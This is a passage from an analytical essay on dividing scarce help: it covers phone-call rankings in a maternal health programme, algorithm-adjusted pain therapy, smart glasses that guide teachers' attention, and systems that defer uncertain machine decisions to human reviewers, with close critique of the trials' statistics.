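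This could have happened because the women in the ranking group were less inclined to listen in the first place and the calls made up for it, or because the starting count, which came from a single week, was unusually low and would have recovered without any calls. The *p*-value accounts for this kind of chance difference in general, but not for the possibility that chance favoured the ranking this time. Mate and colleagues adjusted their results for registration details, but do not list the starting state among them. The true effect is probably between zero and 622, so 32% looks like a generous estimate.

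One regression coefficient in the paper also seems to be a misprint. The coefficients give the average change in drops per woman, so multiplying them by 7,668 should roughly reproduce the totals. The coefficient for the ranking against no calls (−0.0819) implies 628 fewer drops, and the one for the rota against no calls (−0.0137) implies 105, both close to the reported totals. But the coefficient for the ranking against the rota (−0.0068) implies only 52 fewer drops instead of 521, so it should probably be −0.068. The same figure appears in the 2021 version of the paper, the version that Mate and colleagues published in 2022, and Verma and colleagues' 2026 review. The percentages and *p*-values don't appear to be affected.

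A rota might waste calls on women who are already listening. In the first week, these women received 36% of the rota's calls and none of the calls based on the ranking. A charity could avoid this without a model by running a rota only among women who have stopped listening. No group in the trial tested that, so the trial doesn't show how much, if anything, the Whittle index adds beyond this obvious improvement.

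Mate and colleagues also followed the unengaged women whom health workers phoned in the first week. By week seven, 31.2% of those chosen by the ranking were engaged, compared with 13.7% of those chosen by the rota. But the two groups differed, and some women at the top of the ranking might have been more likely to return anyway. It would be fairer to compare the women who were called with similar women who were not.

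### Training the model to make better lists

The system in the 2021 trial predicted each woman's probabilities as accurately as it could and then used them to rank the women. Some errors don't affect the list, so accuracy is not quite what a planner needs. If health workers can phone everyone with an index above 0.38, an error of 0.05 in the index makes no difference for Asha but could mean that Bina loses her call. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model on the results of the list. It adjusts the predictions to increase how much women would listen as a result of the calls, as estimated from past records.

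Verma and colleagues describe a trial of this method with 9,000 women in three groups of 3,000. One group got no calls from health workers. In each of the other two, health workers phoned 300 women a week for six weeks, selected using either the older training method or decision-focused learning. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. The older method prevented 181 drops (10%), and decision-focused learning prevented 560 (31%).

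The researchers checked that similar numbers of women were engaged in each group at the start, so the doubt about the earlier trial applies less to this one. The result for the older method also suggests that the earlier 32% was too high, although the two trials differed in other ways. The review gives no *p*-values for this comparison. The trial supports phoning women according to a well-trained ranking over phoning nobody, but it had no rota, so it does not show how well a sensible one would have done with the same 1,800 calls.

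The gap between the two methods shows that efficiency depends heavily on the estimates. Both used the Whittle index and had the same capacity, but one prevented three times as many drops as the other. Poor estimates also made ranking by benefit less effective in Sharma and Wilder's five trials.

### From listening to health

Listening is only a means to better health, so *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the calls also changed what women knew and did. The researchers randomly divided 34,453 women, in three cohorts by registration date, into a group that could get calls and a control group that could not. They also ran the ranking on the control group to find the women who would have been phoned if calls had been available. Later, interviewers who didn't know which group each woman was in asked women who had recently given birth 23 questions. Answers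 came from 701 women who had taken a call and 850 from the control group.

In the first two cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had taken a call were still taking calcium pills after delivery, compared with 24.4% of the control group (*p* = 0.0413). For iron pills, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (*p* = 0.0981). The iron result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although Dasgupta and colleagues describe it as statistically significant.

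The smallest *p*-value was for the question about the baby's birth weight (*p* = 0.0080), where the average score was 0.836 after a call and 0.766 without one. An answer counted as correct if the weight was 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, and about 99% of both groups said they knew the weight. The score therefore seems to measure how many babies reached a healthy weight, although Dasgupta and colleagues treat the difference as a sign that mothers knew more. An increase in healthy birth weights would be more important than better recall, but also more surprising as the effect of a single phone call.

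With 23 questions, chance would produce about one p-value below 0.05, and none of these results would pass a strict correction for the number of tests. The third cohort showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that its members were already listening more, so a little extra listening taught them nothing new. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

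The groups may also differ in who answers the phone. About 23% of the women health workers tried to call did not pick up, and the survey excluded them. It couldn't exclude women in the control group who would not have picked up, since nobody had tried to call them. The researchers matched women with nearly equal Whittle indices to make the groups more alike, but women who pick up calls may also be more likely to follow health advice. The survey gives some reason to hope that more listening leads to better health. It can't show that a ranking improves health more than a rota, because every woman in the comparison had been near the top of the ranking.

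### The women at the bottom of the list

In the first week of the 2021 trial, all the calls based on the ranking went to women in four of the 40 clusters, while the rota reached 20. The following week, the ranking reached seven. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) explains that such concentration is typical. The Whittle index favours people for whom help makes the most lasting difference, even if the same few people get it every time, and it doesn't guarantee everyone else a minimum amount of help.

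Only some of the women who never get a call have grounds for complaint. Some are already listening and don't need a call. Others, like Chitra, have stopped listening but would probably not respond. Still others would respond nearly as well as the women above them on the list, but miss out week after week because of a small difference in an estimate. In *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) single out this last case, in which someone only slightly less efficient to help may never get any help.

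Need and benefit conflict less here than they did among the smokers, because all the first week's calls went to women who had stopped listening. A woman who isn't called also keeps getting her weekly messages and can still ask for a call. But two women who have stopped listening can have very different chances of being called, and waiting doesn't improve either woman's chances. The ranking may also be wrong about women like Chitra, and nobody will discover any mistake unless health workers phone them.

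### A guaranteed chance of a call

Herlihy and colleagues propose ProbFair, a method that gives each person a fixed probability of being chosen in each round, never below a certain floor. It sets these probabilities to keep people in the good state as much of the time as possible, within the available capacity. Each round, it draws names at random according to these probabilities, always using exactly the available number of calls.

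They tested it on 100 simulated people over 180 rounds, with 20 getting help in each round. The table shows how much of the benefit each policy kept, where doing nothing scores 0% and the Whittle index scores 100%. It also includes a simpler policy that follows the index for most calls but uses others, at random times, to make sure everyone gets help at least once in a set number of rounds.

| Policy | Minimum per person over 180 rounds | Benefit kept |
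|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | None | 100% |
| At least one call every 18 rounds | 10 | 90.8% |
| ProbFair, minimum chance 5.6% | 10 on average | 88.7% |
| At least one call every 10 rounds | 18 | 81.5% |
| ProbFair, minimum chance 10% | 18 on average | 80.8% |
| Rota | 36 | 57.0% |
| Random choice | 36 on average | 50.0% |

Guaranteeing everyone half of an equal share therefore reduced the benefit by about 19%, while giving everyone a full equal share by rota reduced it by 43%. Part of ProbFair's loss is unrelated to equity. Its probabilities don't respond to whether someone is doing well or badly this week, and even with no floor it kept only 97.4% of the benefit. The simpler policy does respond, which may be why it kept slightly more of the benefit while providing a firmer guarantee.

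These results come from simulations, mostly of randomly generated people, and none of the data came from ARMMAN. In a version based on patients who use breathing machines for sleep apnoea, ProbFair kept about 80% of the benefit on average. The percentages refer only to the extra engagement that help produces, which is usually a small part of all engagement. If the 2021 trial's figure of 622 prevented drops is accurate, losing 19% of that benefit would mean about 120 fewer woman-weeks of listening out of nearly 24,000, or 0.5%. The rota in the trial kept only about 16% of the benefit, much less than in the simulation, though this estimate has a large margin of error.

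A floor also gives each woman less when help is scarcer. With 1,000 calls a week for 200,000 women, an equal share is a 0.5% chance of a call each week. A woman guaranteed half of that for 85 weeks would have about a one-in-five chance of ever getting a call, so most women who depend on the floor would notice no difference. This is still better than no chance, and the calls would show how women at the bottom of the list respond.

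### Protecting groups

Killian and colleagues object that an equal minimum can send help to people who would do well without it. They prefer to balance outcomes between groups, such as age groups or sexes, and consider two ways to do so. The first maximises the average result of the worst-off group by giving each call in turn to whichever group is currently expected to do worst. The second maximises Nash welfare, which is the product of the groups' results.

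They illustrate the difference with two groups and two calls. One group's result starts at 1 and rises by 2 with each call, while the other's starts at 4 and rises by 4.

| Aim | Calls to the weaker group | Results of the two groups | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 1 and 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Nash welfare | 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | 24 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 2 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 20 |

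Nash welfare usually falls between the other two because it rewards proportional gains. Going from 1 to 3 triples a group's result, while going from 8 to 12 raises it by only half. Gains therefore count for less as a group does better, which is one version of the extra weight on need in the tutoring example. But the weight depends on the group's total result, which favours small groups. A call that adds 1 raises a total of 5 by 20%, but a total of 25 by only 4%. Killian and colleagues correct for this by expanding the smaller groups on paper until all are the same size, dividing up the calls, and then scaling the numbers back.

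In their simulation of a maternal health programme like ARMMAN's, with 200 women and 60 calls a round, these policies lost at most 15% of the total reward and made the groups' results two to four times more equal. The total includes listening that would have happened without any calls, so this 15% is not comparable with the losses in ProbFair's simulations, which are shares of the added benefit alone. The simulated calls can also reach 30% of the women each round, while ARMMAN can reach only 0.5% a week. With so few calls, changing the policy would have much less effect on both the total reward and equality between groups.

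Strictly prioritizing the worst-off group has the same weakness as strictly prioritizing the worst-off student. In another simulation, two groups hardly responded to help. When more calls were available, the policy of raising the lowest result kept giving them to these groups, and the total fell noticeably. The corrected version of Nash welfare gave the calls to groups that could benefit, and the total fell only slightly.

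Both policies protect groups rather than individuals. Within each group, the calls still go to the women with the highest Whittle index, so Chitra could belong to a favoured group and still never get a call. Much also depends on how the planner defines the groups. The groups in the maternal health simulation differed in how strongly women respond to calls, which a charity would have to estimate. Grouping women by language, income or education would be easier because ARMMAN records these at registration, but the loss from equalising results across those groups might be more or less than 15%.

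Group fairness does not seem to have been part of ARMMAN's own trials. Mate and colleagues named fairness as a topic for future work in 2022, and the five lessons in the 2026 review concern prediction, capacity, health outcomes and working with the charity. Publishing the share of women in each income and language group who got a call, and how much their listening changed, would show whether the ranking disadvantages some groups.

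### At most one call each

ARMMAN did adopt a different limit under SAHELI, which allowed each woman at most one call. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that the charity discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening hadn't changed, partly out of respect for them. It also saw its eligibility rules as a way to share limited calls efficiently and fairly. The limit stops a few women from getting many of the calls, but it doesn't guarantee a call to women at the bottom of the list.

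Timing also matters when a planner can phone Asha only once. The planner may do better to wait until she is about to drop out for good, even if her index is already the highest. The ordinary Whittle index is calculated as if another call were always possible. Xiong and colleagues address this by adding a duplicate set of states to the model. A woman who has had her call moves into the duplicate set, where further calls have no effect. This lets the planner compare calling now with calling later.

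They demonstrate the problem in a simulation of 200 sleep-apnoea patients, of whom 10 could get help in each of ten rounds. When each patient could get help at most once, the ordinary Whittle index achieved 46% of the best possible result under that limit, and another standard method achieved 76%. These figures measure the loss from using a ranking that ignores the limit. Measuring the loss from the limit itself would require comparing the best policies with and without it. The simulation is a hard test because its patients always get worse without help, whereas some of ARMMAN's women start listening again by themselves.

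In ARMMAN's case, the limit may do little harm at first. If 200,000 women were divided evenly into 40 clusters, each would contain 5,000 women, so health workers could make calls for several weeks before running out of women with equally high indices. The smoking trial also found little sign that repeated messages helped. The harm would grow as health workers moved on to women who were less likely to respond.

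The charity could combine this limit with a modest guarantee, for example by reserving 100 of the health workers' 1,000 weekly calls for women chosen at random from those who had stopped listening and had never had a call. These would replace the 100 lowest-ranked calls on the list, which the model estimates produce at most a tenth of the week's benefit, and calling the randomly chosen women would make up some of that loss. If these women responded better than the model predicted, similar women would move up the list once the new records were included.

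## Therapist time in pain treatment and teacher attention in classrooms

ARMMAN's ranking used women's registration details and whether they had listened that week. Software can track people more closely when patients report symptoms daily or pupils solve problems on a screen. Researchers have used such data to divide therapists' time among people with chronic pain and to show teachers which pupils were stuck on algebra. Average results stayed as good or improved in both cases, but the evidence that the worst-off also benefited is much stronger for the classrooms.

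### A long call, a short call or a recording

Cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic pain teaches people skills for living with pain, such as relaxing and changing unhelpful thoughts. A standard course is ten weekly sessions with a therapist. Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, cite a survey in which half of the facilities run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had no psychological services for pain. They planned a trial of a programme that would save therapists' time by adjusting each patient's treatment every week.

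Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022) published the results under the same title. They randomized 278 VA patients with chronic back pain to two versions of a ten-week course. In the standard version, a therapist offered every patient a 45-minute phone call each week. In the other, patients answered a short automated call every day about their step count, sleep, pain, mood and skills practice. Each week, an algorithm assigned each patient a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message in which a therapist commented on the patient's reports.

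The algorithm used reinforcement learning, like the model of the smokers, but it kept learning during the trial. Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022) explains that the algorithm scored each patient's week by step count and by how much pain had interfered with daily life. It then calculated a score for each of the three options. The researchers assigned patients to the AI-assisted and standard versions in a ratio of 1.4 to 1, to give the algorithm more data.

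The main outcome was a disability questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, where lower is better. Patients in the adjusted version scored 0.72 points lower than the others after three months (95% interval −2.06 to 0.62) and 1.24 points lower after six (−2.48 to 0). The trial aimed to show that the adjusted version, which used less therapist time, was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did so at both points.

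| Result | Treatment adjusted by the algorithm | Standard therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed treatment | 82% | 57% |
| Clinically meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
| Clinically meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |

The evidence that adjusted treatment was no worse is stronger than the evidence that it was better. The average difference in disability at six months was barely statistically significant, and the secondary outcomes did not differ significantly. The patients were also unusual, with an average age of 64, and 89% were men.

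According to the paper, as quoted by Healio, the adjusted version needed only 30% of the clinician time of weekly 45-minute sessions, or 135 minutes per patient instead of 450. The abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, gives the figure only as less than half. Missed sessions may explain the difference. If patients completed 82% of sessions in the adjusted version and 57% in the standard one, therapists would actually have spent about 43% as much time on the adjusted version.

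With 1,000 hours of therapist time, a clinic could treat 133 patients at 450 minutes each, and about 25 would report a meaningful improvement in disability. At 135 minutes each, it could treat 444, and about 164 would report such an improvement. Even if the shorter treatment took 225 minutes per patient, half the standard time, the clinic could treat 267 and expect about 99 to improve. These figures overstate the benefit because some patients would have improved without therapy, and the trial had no untreated group to show how many.

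The people who could gain most from the therapist time saved are probably not in the trial. A veteran whose local facility offers no psychological treatment for pain is worse off, in this respect, than anyone who gets a short call instead of a long one. Using the saved time to treat those veterans would increase the total benefit and help the worst-off, but they would gain nothing if the VA employed fewer therapists instead.

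### Who hears less from a therapist

John Piette, who led the trial, said in the university's press release that AI could help give each person "as much attention as they need" without using scarce resources on patients who don't benefit. These are two different rules, because under the first, patients get shorter calls when they are getting better, while under the second, patients who are doing badly also get shorter calls if a therapist seems to make no difference to them.

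The 2016 protocol describes the first rule. Every patient would start with an hour-long call, those who responded well would step down to shorter calls and then recordings, and those who needed more would move back up. But an algorithm that chooses whatever is predicted to improve a patient's score can also produce the second rule. A total of 135 minutes over ten weeks is less than one short call a week, so patients must have received only a recording in some weeks. The average results can't show whether the patients who got these recordings were recovering or had stopped responding.

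*An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) followed 228people who had gone to an emergency department in Michigan with pain and reported some misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, an algorithm chose between a brief automated call, a longer automated call and a 20-minute call from a counsellor. It chose an automated call when it predicted that a counsellor would do no better.

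| Misuse score at the start | Patients | Weeks when the algorithm chose a counsellor | Weeks with a completed counsellor call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 65 | 21.0% | 12.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 115 | 23.2% | 13.0% |
| 6 or more | 48 | 21.0% | 13.6% |

The algorithm could use patients' starting scores, and no rule required it to divide the counsellors' time equally between risk groups, but it gave the highest-risk patients no more time than the lowest-risk ones. Call completion also differed little between the groups.

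Over more than two years, the share of counsellor calls fell from 33.5% to 16.4%, partly because the algorithm started by choosing all three options equally often. Patients reported a risk score each week, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7. Among those who had started with the most misuse, the estimated score, adjusted for how far each patient had got through the programme, fell from 2.3 at the start of the study to 1.3 after 120 weeks. The other groups did not improve significantly, mainly because they had little room to improve. About 81% of all weekly scores were already 1.

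There is only weak evidence that the worst-off gained most. The analysis left out the patients randomly assigned to usual care, so it compares later patients with earlier ones. Anyone who took no opioid pills in a week scored 1, so scores would have improved if doctors had simply prescribed fewer pills. Extra human attention can't explain this, because scores improved as counsellor calls became rarer. At best, the algorithm got better at matching patients with the right kind of session.

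### Would a random mix have worked as well?

The back-pain trial compared two whole treatment packages, so it doesn't show how much the algorithm's choices contributed. Patients in the adjusted version also had a daily call and shorter sessions, which may have been easier to fit around work and family. They might have done equally well if someone had assigned the long calls, short calls and recordings at random.

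Earlier results make this plausible. In *Interactive Voice Response-Based Self-management for Chronic Back Pain*, Heapy, Higgins and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 125 VA patients to weekly in-person sessions with a therapist or to a self-help manual with weekly recorded feedback. Both groups reported their symptoms by automated phone call. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the benefits were small but equivalent. MIMS's *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain* reports that in a larger trial of 764 patients, those who worked through the therapy themselves with recorded feedback from coaches did modestly better on pain interference than those who had a clinician.

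Recordings can work as well as therapists on average even if some patients do much better with a therapist and others do better with a recording because they can listen when it suits them. If recordings worked as well for everyone, a clinic could give every patient the same cheap treatment and would not need to ration therapists. An algorithm is useful only if it can tell which patients do better with which treatment. A trial could test this by giving a third group the same number of long calls, short calls and recordings as the algorithm's group, but assigned at random.

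### Glasses that show who is stuck

Tutoring software for schools corrects pupils' errors and adapts the problems to what each pupil knows. This frees the teacher to walk around and help, but pupils become harder to keep track of because they may all be working on different things. Waiting for them to ask for help is unreliable. Kenneth Holstein, who helped develop the glasses described in The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers*, told the publication that people generally assume the pupils who most need help are the least likely to raise a hand.

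*Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes smart glasses called Lumilo, which show a teacher icons floating above pupils' heads. A red question mark means that a pupil seems unlikely to master a skill without help beyond the software, which is almost exactly what "need" means in this context. The teacher can also open a screen that shows the pupil's recent errors.

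The researchers tested Lumilo with 343 pupils in 18 middle-school classes. Each class used software for solving linear equations over two lessons, with a 15-minute test before and after. They randomly assigned the classes to three conditions:

| Condition | What the teacher could see |
|---|---|
| No glasses | The classroom, and pupils' screens over their shoulders |
| Glasses without analytics | Any pupil's screen from a distance |
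| Full Lumilo | Any pupil's screen, icons showing who needed help, and details of their errors |

Pupils learned more with full Lumilo than in either of the other conditions. Part of the benefit came from the glasses, even without the analytics. Pupils may have worked harder when they knew the teacher could see their screens, or teachers may have made good use of the extra view.

With full Lumilo, teachers also spent much more of their time with pupils who had scored low on the first test. Those pupils improved more than similar pupils in the other two conditions, while high scorers did about as well as they would have otherwise. In the other conditions, the pupils who already knew most gained most from the software. Full Lumilo weakened this pattern and narrowed the final gap between high and low scorers.

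In these classrooms, moving teachers' time from stronger to weaker pupils increased total learning and helped the worst-off. The stronger pupils seem to have lost little, perhaps because the software was already giving them what they needed. The four-user tutoring example could not produce this outcome, because the tutor there had to take a session from someone who would have gained from it.

The stronger pupils may have lost something that the trial could not detect. If many of them already scored near the top of a short test on equations, a small loss would be hard to see. Differences between teachers could also have affected the results, although the analysis allowed for classes and teachers to differ. The trial had only eight teachers, and each could have taught in all three conditions only if there had been at least 24 classes.

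Lumilo may also have made each minute of help more useful, because it told teachers when a pupil was stuck and what the pupil had got wrong. The effect should therefore not all be credited to giving weaker pupils more time. A teacher with a list of last term's lowest marks could spend just as much time with the same pupils and achieve less. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some teachers the list and others the live information.

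### What teachers want to know

Teachers had a large part in designing Lumilo. The researchers asked them what "superpowers" they would like in the classroom, then tested prototypes with them. In BOLD's *Augmented reality smart glasses to boost learning in the classroom*, Holstein said many of the ideas involved being able to look at the class and see how pupils were doing. In the trial, the icons were only suggestions, but teachers with full Lumilo still chose to spend more time with weaker pupils. This suggests they were willing to divide their time by need once they could see who needed help.

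The teachers did not want software to decide for them whom to help. In one pilot lesson, the glasses warned a teacher that a pupil might be off task. The teacher knew that this was out of character and asked how the pupil was feeling. The pupil had just been through a break-up, and the teacher offered a day off from maths. An algorithm that assigned the teacher's time would have counted this conversation as a failed attempt to help with equations.

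Other designs are better suited to dividing attention equally. *The TA Framework* (An, Holstein and colleagues, 2020) includes a set of classroom lights that show teachers how they have divided their time among pupils. A teacher who saw that one light had stayed dim all lesson could go to that pupil even if nothing seemed wrong. A design can also combine the two kinds of information, since a teacher might want to know both which pupils are stuck and which have had no attention for days.

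Teachers who want to see who needs help must still decide how much time they think they owe the other pupils. For a conference paper listed by NC State in 2026, Qiao Jin, YiChen Yu and colleagues interviewed nine maths teachers as part of a study of how earlier help and signs of struggle affect whom teachers choose to help. A teacher who passes over a struggling pupil because that pupil has already had help is giving some weight to sharing help equally. The researchers note that little is known about these decisions, or about whether the benefits of a teacher's help last beyond the lesson.

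The next version of the glasses may provide better evidence. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a project worth almost $2 million, running until June 2027, that plans to test recommendations about whom to help. If teachers often override these recommendations, we could learn more about equal shares from their reasons than from asking them a general question about fairness.

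### When the neediest gain most

Need predicted benefit in the algebra classes but not among the smokers, where people who were putting in little effort tended to gain less from a message. A small change to the earlier notation helps to explain the difference. If *uᵢ* is someone's chance of success without attention, the most that attention can add is 1 − *uᵢ*. Let *rᵢ* be the fraction of this gap that it closes. The benefit is then:

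*bᵢ* = *rᵢ*(1 − *uᵢ*)

If attention closes the same fraction of everyone's gap, the neediest person gains most. More generally, a needier person *i* gains more than person *j* whenever:

*rᵢ* / *rⱼ* > (1 − *uⱼ*) / (1 − *uᵢ*)

In the tutoring example, A and B have chances of 0.60 and 0.10 without a tutor, which leaves gaps to certainty of 0.40 and 0.90. B gains more from a session as long as the fraction of B's gap it closes is at least 45% as large as the fraction of A's. A session closes half of A's gap but only 11% of B's, so A gains more. B would gain more if a better-designed session closed about 23% of B's gap.

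Need is therefore a good guide to benefit when people start at very different levels but respond similarly to help, or when those doing well have almost no room to improve, as with the low-risk patients in the opioid programme. It is a poor guide when the cause of someone's difficulty also makes help less effective. For example, someone who has lost interest in quitting smoking may not read a message about it. A pupil stuck on an equation, by contrast, may need only a question from the teacher to continue.

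In the pilot lessons, teachers using Lumilo spent about 24 seconds per visit on average. They often just asked what the pupil should do next or offered some encouragement. Holstein and Aleven observed that this often got pupils unstuck. Pupils could then continue with the software's help, so a brief visit could improve the rest of the lesson.

### Too late, too short or too public

A teacher's visit to a stuck pupil is worth less near the end of a lesson. Suppose a pupil gets stuck ten minutes into a 40-minute lesson. A teacher who arrives two minutes later makes the remaining 28 minutes of practice more useful, but one who arrives 35 minutes into the lesson improves only the last five. By then the pupil has been stuck for much longer and looks needier, but has less to gain that day. A teacher who always goes to whoever has been stuck longest may therefore keep arriving too late. A late visit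 is worth more if the pupil would otherwise still be stuck in the next lesson.

Timing also matters in therapy. Piette, Thomas and colleagues write that patients' motivation to change fades quickly after they leave an emergency department, and that early sessions of psychotherapy tend to help more than later ones. Late in their study, the algorithm chose a counsellor for 21.2% of patients' first sessions but 13.8% of their last. If a clinic saved its counsellors for people who were still doing badly after two months, the counsellors would probably do less good.

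Other people need more help than a short visit can provide. Classes in the Lumilo trial had about 19 pupils each, so an equal split of a 40-minute lesson would give each pupil about two minutes. Even a teacher who spent the whole lesson with five pupils could give each only eight minutes. That may be enough for a pupil who forgot to change a sign, but not for one who never learned to work with negative numbers. The red question mark could appear above both pupils, and the teacher might keep returning to the second without that pupil making much progress. The school could help that pupil more by arranging separate tuition, which would also free the teacher to help others.

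Neither study provides much evidence about people in this position. The opioid programme excluded anyone with a moderate or severe opioid use disorder or an immediate risk of self-harm, so its "highest-risk" patients were people whom a 20-minute call might help. The Lumilo analysis left out 57 of the 343 pupils because they missed at least one day. Pupils who are often absent may be among those who most need help, but the teacher's glasses only show icons above pupils who are in the room.

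A similar problem arises when patients stop reporting how they are doing. In the back-pain trial, the algorithm had the data it needed for 94% of its decisions. In the opioid programme, patients answered only about half of their automated calls, and the algorithm filled gaps with the most recent week that had any information. If patients stopped answering because they had got worse, the algorithm could keep giving them recordings based on an earlier good week. When Piette, Krein and colleagues simulated their programme before the trial, it was slower to reduce human contact for patients with more missing data. This is a sensible precaution, since losing touch with someone in trouble is worse than keeping a therapist on the case for an extra week.

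Attention can also embarrass people. Although only the teacher sees Lumilo's icons, the whole class can see whose desk the teacher keeps visiting. Pupils may hide their difficulties to avoid the embarrassment, or take the visits as a sign that the teacher thinks they are slow, much as some motivated people take a coach's support as a sign that the coach doubts them. The trial measured learning over two lessons, which is probably too short a time for pupils to get a reputation for being slow. A teacher who used the glasses all year might have to weigh the benefits of each visit against its effect on how pupils see themselves.

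A brief stop at every desk would make the longer visits less conspicuous. At ten seconds each, the stops would take about three minutes in a class of 19, leaving most of the lesson for pupils who are stuck. They would also let the teacher notice pupils whose problems the software can't detect, such as the one with the break-up. In this case, giving every pupil a small, equal share of attention could make it easier to help the worst-off.

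## Which uncertain machine decisions go to a human reviewer

People who review automated decisions about loans, payments or X-rays usually see only the cases a machine passes to them, so they can't notice problems in the rest. Passing a decision to a person instead of making it is called deferral. The simplest rule is to defer the cases the machine is least sure about. This can remove many errors, but it can also use reviewers' time on cases they can't judge any better than the machine, and it can miss groups of people about whom the machine is confidently wrong.

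### Uncertainty is need, not benefit

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, describe a deferral system with two parts. A classifier gives an answer to each case, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A "rejector" then decides whether to keep that answer or ask a radiologist. Write *r*(*x*) = 1 if the system defers case *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to:

minimise P(final answer is wrong), subject to P(*r*(*x*) = 1) ≤ *β*

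The radiologist gives the final answer when the system defers, and otherwise the classifier's answer stands. *β* is the share of cases that radiologists have time for, which can be small. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online fraud, where analysts might check 5% of purchases.

In the notation from the tutoring example, *u* is now the chance that the machine alone gets a case right, *h* is the chance that the reviewer would, and the benefit of a review is *h* − *u*. The machine's uncertainty, 1 − *u*, measures need. Deferring the most uncertain cases therefore serves the worst-off first, and it has the same weakness as serving the worst-off students first.

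| X-ray | Machine's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance | Machine's uncertainty | Benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Unusual angle | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Routine | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

Suppose a radiologist has time to check only one of three X-rays: a blurred one, one taken from an unusual angle, and a routine one. Ranking them by the machine's uncertainty would send her the blurred one, which she can hardly read either. She would do ten times as much good by checking the one taken from an unusual angle. The routine X-ray should stay with the machine even if she has time to spare. If some mistakes do more harm than others, as a missed disease does compared with a false alarm, the system should compare expected harm instead of chances of error.

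The two rankings agree when the reviewer is equally good at every case, just as they did for a tutor whose sessions guaranteed a pass. Otherwise, choosing cases well requires knowing where this reviewer improves on the machine. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that if a human must take a fixed share of cases, it is best to assign them the ones where their advantage over the machine is largest, even if they are better at everything.

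Many organisations lack the data to estimate a reviewer's advantage over the machine. Leitão and colleagues point out that standard methods need a human answer for every case in the training data, but fraud analysts mostly see cases where the machine was unsure, so their records give little evidence of how well they would judge the rest. An organisation without this data can reasonably start by using the classifier's uncertainty to choose cases for review, since the classifier already supplies it.

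Some methods train the classifier and the rejector together, so the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep. This can make the pair more accurate, but Leitão and colleagues warn that it also makes the system fragile. If several analysts are off sick, the machine has to decide cases it never properly learned to judge.

### The best reviewer can't take every case

Most organisations have several reviewers, each with a limited workload. Suppose Maria and Tom can each check one suspicious payment. Maria has a 95% chance of correctly judging a foreign card payment and a 90% chance for a possible account theft. Tom's chances are 90% and 60%. If the card payment arrives first and goes to Maria because she is better at judging it, Tom gets the account theft, and together they can expect 1.55 correct decisions. If Tom takes the card payment and leaves the account theft to Maria, they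 can expect 1.80. Maria should therefore take the account theft, even though she is slightly better at card payments, because Tom is much worse at judging account thefts.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that makes this kind of assignment for a batch of cases. A classifier estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. A second model, trained on past cases that each had only one reviewer, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the payment correctly. The system then searches for the assignments with the lowest expected cost, given how many cases each analyst can take that day. These workload limits enter only at this last step, so a manager can change them when someone is away without retraining either model.

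In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The simulated analysts didn't get tired or change their habits when the system started sending them harder cases. Real reviewers might become less accurate if every case they saw was difficult.

Cases also arrive one at a time, so a system can't compare each case with later ones before assigning it. Wu and colleagues handle this with a counter for each person or model. If a reviewer should take 10% of cases, their counter rises by 0.9 whenever they get one and falls by 0.1 whenever they don't, though never below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of the counter from the reviewer's expected accuracy before choosing who gets the next case. After a busy spell, the reviewer gets only cases where they would help a great deal. The amount subtracted is a running estimate of what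 economists call a shadow price, the value of the reviewer's time in its best alternative use.

Sending a case to a human reviewer can delay other cases, and *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) includes this delay in a model of review queues at social media companies. A fixed cut-off for uncertainty sends too many cases when business is heavy and too few when reviewers are idle. Their method sends a case to a reviewer only if the expected harm from leaving it to the machine outweighs the delay to others, which they estimate from the number of similar cases already waiting. The same case might therefore get a review when the queue is short and none when it is long. This is efficient, but two customers with identical cases could reasonably ask why only one of them got a human review.

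Lykouris and Weng also show that a reviewer is sometimes more useful on cases that don't look borderline. Suppose one kind of payment is equally likely to earn a shop €10 or lose it €10. Whether the machine approves or rejects it, the shop makes €5 less on average than it would with a reviewer who always knows the truth. Another kind earns €40 nine times out of ten but loses €160 the other time. Approving it earns €20 on average, so it doesn't look borderline, but a reviewer who stopped the bad payments would save the shop €16 on average. The shop should review the second kind first, even though the machine is right to approve it 90% of the time.

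### A hundred reviews for two groups

The choice of cases to review affects which people the corrections help, as well as how many mistakes get corrected and how serious they are. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 benefit claims. It gets 45 of Group A's 900 claims wrong and 20 of Group B's 100 claims wrong. Reviewers can check 100 claims and correct every error they find.

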